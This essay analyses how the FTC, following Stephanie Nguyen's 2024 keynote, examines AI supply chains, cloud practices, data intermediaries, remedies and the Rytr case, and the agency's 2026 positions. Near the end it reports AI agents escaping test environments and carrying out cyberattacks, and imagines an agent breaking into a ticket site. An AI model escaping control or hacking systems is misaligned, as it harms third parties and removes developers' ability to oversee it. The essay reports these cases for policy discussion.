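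Meyer, Edelson and Macko all have good reason to think well of technologists, and none of them cited a study comparing similar cases with and without a technologist. Edelson said she had saved the government a lot of money compared with what it paid her, but she gave no figures. A simple comparison could easily mislead, because agencies presumably give their few technologists the hardest cases, which may take longer and end worse even if the technologists help a great deal. Better measures would be how many follow-up demands a team sends before it has complete data, or how often companies get around their settlements.

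## How Nguyen would have regulators examine AI supply chains and data

In her June 2024 keynote in Rio at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, Nguyen advised regulators to start with how a company makes money. She argued that a business that profits from data will design its products to collect more of it. She was giving her own views, not the FTC's.

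This is why she had given up on notice and choice, the approach to privacy that relies on people reading disclosures and consenting to them. She said it leaves users to work through the complexity, gives them an illusion of control and does not change what the company earns from their data. She cited research suggesting that thousands of European websites may be claiming a legitimate business interest to override visitors' choices. She also said notice and choice had "the opposite of its intended effect" by emboldening companies to collect data recklessly. This last claim is harder to establish because nobody knows how much data companies would have collected without notice and choice.

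In her closing recap, Nguyen said regulators should examine the layers of technology beneath a product and the intermediaries that consumers never see, and design remedies that act near the source of the harm.

### The layers of an AI product

A chatbot depends on a model, the model depends on data and cloud computing, and cloud computing depends on chips. At the FTC's January 2024 summit on AI, the Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman pointed out that there are fewer suppliers at each step down (FTC, 2024). Several companies offered models, but three dominated cloud computing. One company designed most of the advanced chips, another manufactured most of them, and only one made the photolithography equipment needed to produce them. A supplier with so few rivals can raise its prices or favour its own products.

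Dave Rauchwerk, who had founded a chip company, told the summit that the big cloud companies were now making their own chips, so a chip startup could not tell investors that those companies would ever buy from it. He had found about 5,000 venture capitalists investing in AI startups and only 300 investing in chip startups. But chips are also slow and expensive to develop, which could deter investors regardless of what the cloud companies did.

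Nguyen's main example of enforcement at this layer was Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also use. She said the FTC "blocked" the purchase in 2021, but the agency's January 2025 list of achievements, *Technology is at an Inflection Point*, uses the more accurate word "challenged". The FTC alleged that the merger would lock up key inputs and make it harder for startups to develop products such as self-driving cars. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, probably in part because of the challenge, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations.

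Nguyen added that Nvidia was still the leading maker of AI chips and that investors valued Arm at more than twice Nvidia's multiple of expected earnings. This suggests that losing the deal hurt neither company. A better measure of success would be whether startups found it easier to get chip designs, but she offered no evidence on that. To judge such a merger, an agency has to know which chips can replace each other and how much software a customer would have to rewrite to switch.

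For cloud computing, Nguyen relied on answers to a public request for information. People who responded complained about three practices:

- **Licensing limits.** A software company's licence can restrict customers from running its programs on another company's cloud.
- **Exit fees.** Putting data into a cloud is easy, but taking it out can be expensive. At a fee of 9 cents a gigabyte, for example, a customer with 500 terabytes would pay $45,000 to leave.
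- **Minimum-spend contracts.** Suppose a customer has promised a provider $10 million a year and needs exactly that much. A rival offers a database for $700,000 that the provider sells for $1 million. If the customer takes the offer, it still owes the full $10 million and pays $10.7 million in total.

Nguyen presented these as complaints, not findings. Customers may also get a good discount for promising to spend a lot. An engineer can help tell the cases apart by estimating what it costs the provider to move the data, or by checking whether a program needs the restriction. Nguyen raised a similar problem with companies that cite privacy and security when they refuse to make their products work with a competitor's. The risk is sometimes real, and a lawyer alone would struggle to tell when.

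The third layer she described in Rio consisted of deals between companies. The FTC's January 2024 orders to five AI and cloud companies were still open then, and her office published its staff's findings a year later. The findings covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies also developed their own AI models. Each cloud company had therefore invested in a company that it also supplied and competed with.

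FTC staff found that the cloud companies had "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees, according to Investing.com's *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). Their report also found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others might not be able to get. Another concern was access to computing power and engineering talent, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). Lawyers can read the contracts, but judging how useful the sensitive information would be to a competitor takes someone who knows how companies build models.

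A right in a contract does not prove that anyone used it to harm competition. Ferguson (2025) raised a similar objection in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he found the report useful but disagreed with including a section in which staff "speculate" about effects on competition. He opposed releasing the surveillance pricing findings the same month, so his fairly favorable view of this report suggests that technologists can produce facts that both parties value, even when they disagree about what those facts imply.

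Nguyen also discussed open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. She thought they had strong potential to help innovation and competition because a company can build on one without training its own. Their value depends on the licence, which may include restrictions such as limits on commercial use by large companies. She also warned that criminals can more easily use them for scams, disinformation and nonconsensual sexual images. Open weights reduce dependence on a few model developers, but users still need chips to run the models and often a cloud provider.

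### Intermediaries that consumers don't see

The FTC's case against GoodRx, a telehealth and prescription drug company, is Nguyen's clearest example of a hidden intermediary. The agency alleged that GoodRx disclosed customers' health information to Facebook, Google and others without telling the customers. The complaint involved tracking pixels, the kind of code Meyer found on a small-town newspaper's website.

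When someone opens a page about a drug, a pixel on the page makes their browser contact an advertising company's server, even if they don't click on anything. The browser can send the page's address along with an identifier for that person or device. If the address contains the drug's name, the company can connect the person with a likely illness.

A technologist can record this traffic from an ordinary browser and compare it with what the company promised. But only the companies' records would show what the advertising company did with the data, or what the health company sent from its own servers.

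Companies sometimes reply that they have made the data anonymous by hashing it, which means turning an identifier such as an email address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. But the same method always turns the same address into the same string, so two companies that both hold the address can match their records without exchanging it. Ed Felten called hashing "vastly overrated" as a way to anonymize data in 2012, when he was the FTC's chief technologist, and Nguyen said the agency still heard similar claims of anonymity.

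Data brokers are another intermediary. One of them, InMarket, had nearly 2,000 lists of people to target, with names such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". An investigator has to understand that a phone's location on Sunday mornings may be enough to put its owner on the first list, even if the data doesn't include a name. Nguyen also counted software that landlords can use to collude on rents as an intermediary, since a tenant sees only the final price. The FTC and the Justice Department argued in a joint brief that "price fixing through an algorithm is still price fixing."

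The surveillance pricing study showed that Nguyen's advice to examine what is behind a product works best when the agency also questions the company that sells it.

### Remedies near the source of the harm

In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that the company's system had wrongly tagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete biometric information, and it must test and document the accuracy of any such system before using it. The order bars it from using low-quality images, which make false matches more likely.

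Suppose a system scans 10,000 shoppers, five of whom are known shoplifters, and wrongly flags one innocent person in every thousand. Staff will get about ten false alerts and at most five correct ones, so most of the people they confront will be innocent. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy. If blurry photographs double the error rate, the false alerts rise to about twenty. Whoever writes the order has to know to ask how often the system flags innocent people, separately for each group of customers.

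The FTC alleged that Everalbum, a photo app developer, had misled people about its use of facial recognition and had kept photos and videos from accounts that users had deactivated. The company had to delete those photos and videos and destroy the models and algorithms it had developed with them. A trained model keeps working without its training data, so deleting only the photos and videos would have let Everalbum keep what it had gained from them. To enforce such a requirement, an agency needs someone who can trace which models the company trained on which data, including later versions built from earlier ones.

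It is unclear how often the FTC has used model deletion. Nguyen counted "nearly a dozen" more recent cases and named nine. In January 2025, the FTC listed five: Avast, Amazon Alexa, Kurbo, Ring and Edmodo. It classified Rite Aid, X-Mode and InMarket, which Nguyen had counted, as data deletion instead. The FTC's list may be incomplete, but the remedy is probably rarer than she suggested.

Model deletion also has limits that she did not discuss. If a developer has published a model's weights, destroying its own copy leaves everyone else's intact. None of the orders she named involved a large general-purpose model, and an agency would presumably hesitate to order a company to destroy one that millions of people used.

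Her examples are better evidence for technical expertise than for her own office. The FTC finalised the Everalbum settlement in May 2021, five months before she became acting chief technologist, and announced the GoodRx case in the month it created the office. The agency also kept relying on notice. It accused GoodRx of failing to notify people, Everalbum of deceiving them, and the data broker X-Mode of collecting location data without informed consent. It based these cases on broken promises or missing disclosures, but its remedies did not leave everything to the user's consent. GoodRx, for example, may not share sensitive health data for advertising at all.

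### Rytr and the limits of looking upstream

An agency that examines more layers could hold more companies responsible. At the 2024 summit, Khan said the FTC wanted to match liability to "capability and control" by finding whoever was "driving or enabling the lawbreaking", according to the FTC. She compared this with robocalls, where the agency had pursued both the telemarketers and the internet phone companies that carried the calls. Nguyen quoted the same principle in Rio. The principle doesn't specify how much a company has to do before it counts as enabling someone else's offence.

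The FTC tested this three months later in its case against Rytr, which sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that generated consumer reviews from a user's prompts. The commissioners approved the final order 3–2 in December 2024. According to the FTC, it barred the company from selling any service "dedicated to – or promoted as" generating reviews.

Ferguson, joined by Holyoak, dissented. He argued that the FTC could not call a practice unfair without proof of injury, and that the maker of a tool with many uses should not be punished because others could use it to deceive. He also warned that regulating AI this way "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle", as Mondaq's *No More Rytr's Block* quotes him. A weakness in the complaint supported him, since it alleged that the tool's detailed reviews would almost certainly be false but not that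 users had posted any of them.

On 22 December 2025, the FTC set the order aside. Ferguson was by then chair, and he and Mark Meador were the only commissioners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). They concluded that the facts in the complaint did not show a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. The decision was the first FTC action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review its past orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

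Ferguson was right about the missing evidence, but "a tool with many uses" describes Rytr's whole package better than it describes the feature the FTC objected to. The order left the company free to sell tools for essays, poems and song lyrics. A feature that invents detailed experiences for a customer review has few honest uses, although someone could use it to tidy up a real opinion.

Technologists could also have helped here by looking in Rytr's records for accounts that generated reviews in bulk, then searching shopping sites for the same text. If they had found matches, the FTC would have had evidence of deception instead of a prediction. They could not have settled the legal question of how much responsibility Rytr bore for what its customers posted.

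### The FTC's positions in 2026

Ferguson's FTC now agrees with Nguyen about looking for bottlenecks in the supply chain behind AI products. In August 2026, he said the biggest risks to competition in AI lay in chips, energy and construction (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). He worried that existing monopolies could squeeze AI developers, or that a company could buy control of a chokepoint. The layers Nguyen described in Rio did not include energy or construction, but adding them is sensible now that developers need so many data centres.

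He was less worried than she was about the models themselves. He called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases. Frequent releases are good evidence of competition, but they don't show whether developers depend on the same few investors and suppliers, the question the partnerships study had examined.

The two approaches differ most over data. Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, has brought no new cases against data brokers, according to The Record's 2026 interview *'We're not trying to remake the economy'*. He pointed to an existing lawsuit against the broker Kochava and to 13 letters he had sent about another law. He said it was "foolish" of his predecessors to dismiss the benefits of data practices. The legal test for unfairness requires the agency to weigh benefits, and Nguyen said little about them in Rio. But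 the agency needs the technical staff she wanted to weigh them properly, because a company will describe the benefits of its own data collection favorably.

Mufarrige also said that "substantive regulation of AI" should not be the FTC's role, and *Where the FTC Stands on AI* (DiResta, 2026) reported that he did not want new AI rules. The agency nevertheless opened a large investigation under existing law in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covers METR, which evaluates AI models for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

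On 14 October the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies promised with what their systems did. Nguyen had called for this in Rio, where she asked about companies that claim "full safety, security, or transparency" and said the agency needed people who could assess such claims.

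Ferguson and Nguyen also agree that existing law applies to AI. Ferguson objects to describing agents as if they were people, because he thinks companies do this to avoid liability for what they caused. He said in September that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This is consistent with his dissent in Rytr, because customers in that case would have had to choose to deceive people, whereas the agents that escaped were under the developers' own control.

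Other laws may not reach these incidents so easily. Stanciuc (2026) reported doubts among experts that US law covers rogue agents in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are a poor fit because they depend on a person's intent. The FTC can avoid that problem because a practice can be unfair or deceptive without intent to harm. But the agency still has to connect an attack on another company's website to an injury or a misleading claim that affects consumers.

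A harder case would be one in which a customer asks an agent to find cheap concert tickets and it breaks into a seller's website to get them. Under Ferguson's comparison with a tool, the customer would be responsible for having given the instruction, but the customer asked for nothing illegal. Under Khan's principle, the developer would also be responsible, because it could have limited what the agent was able to do. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and here he and Nguyen would both need a log of what the customer asked for, what permissions the agent had and what it did, as well as someone at the agency who can read it.
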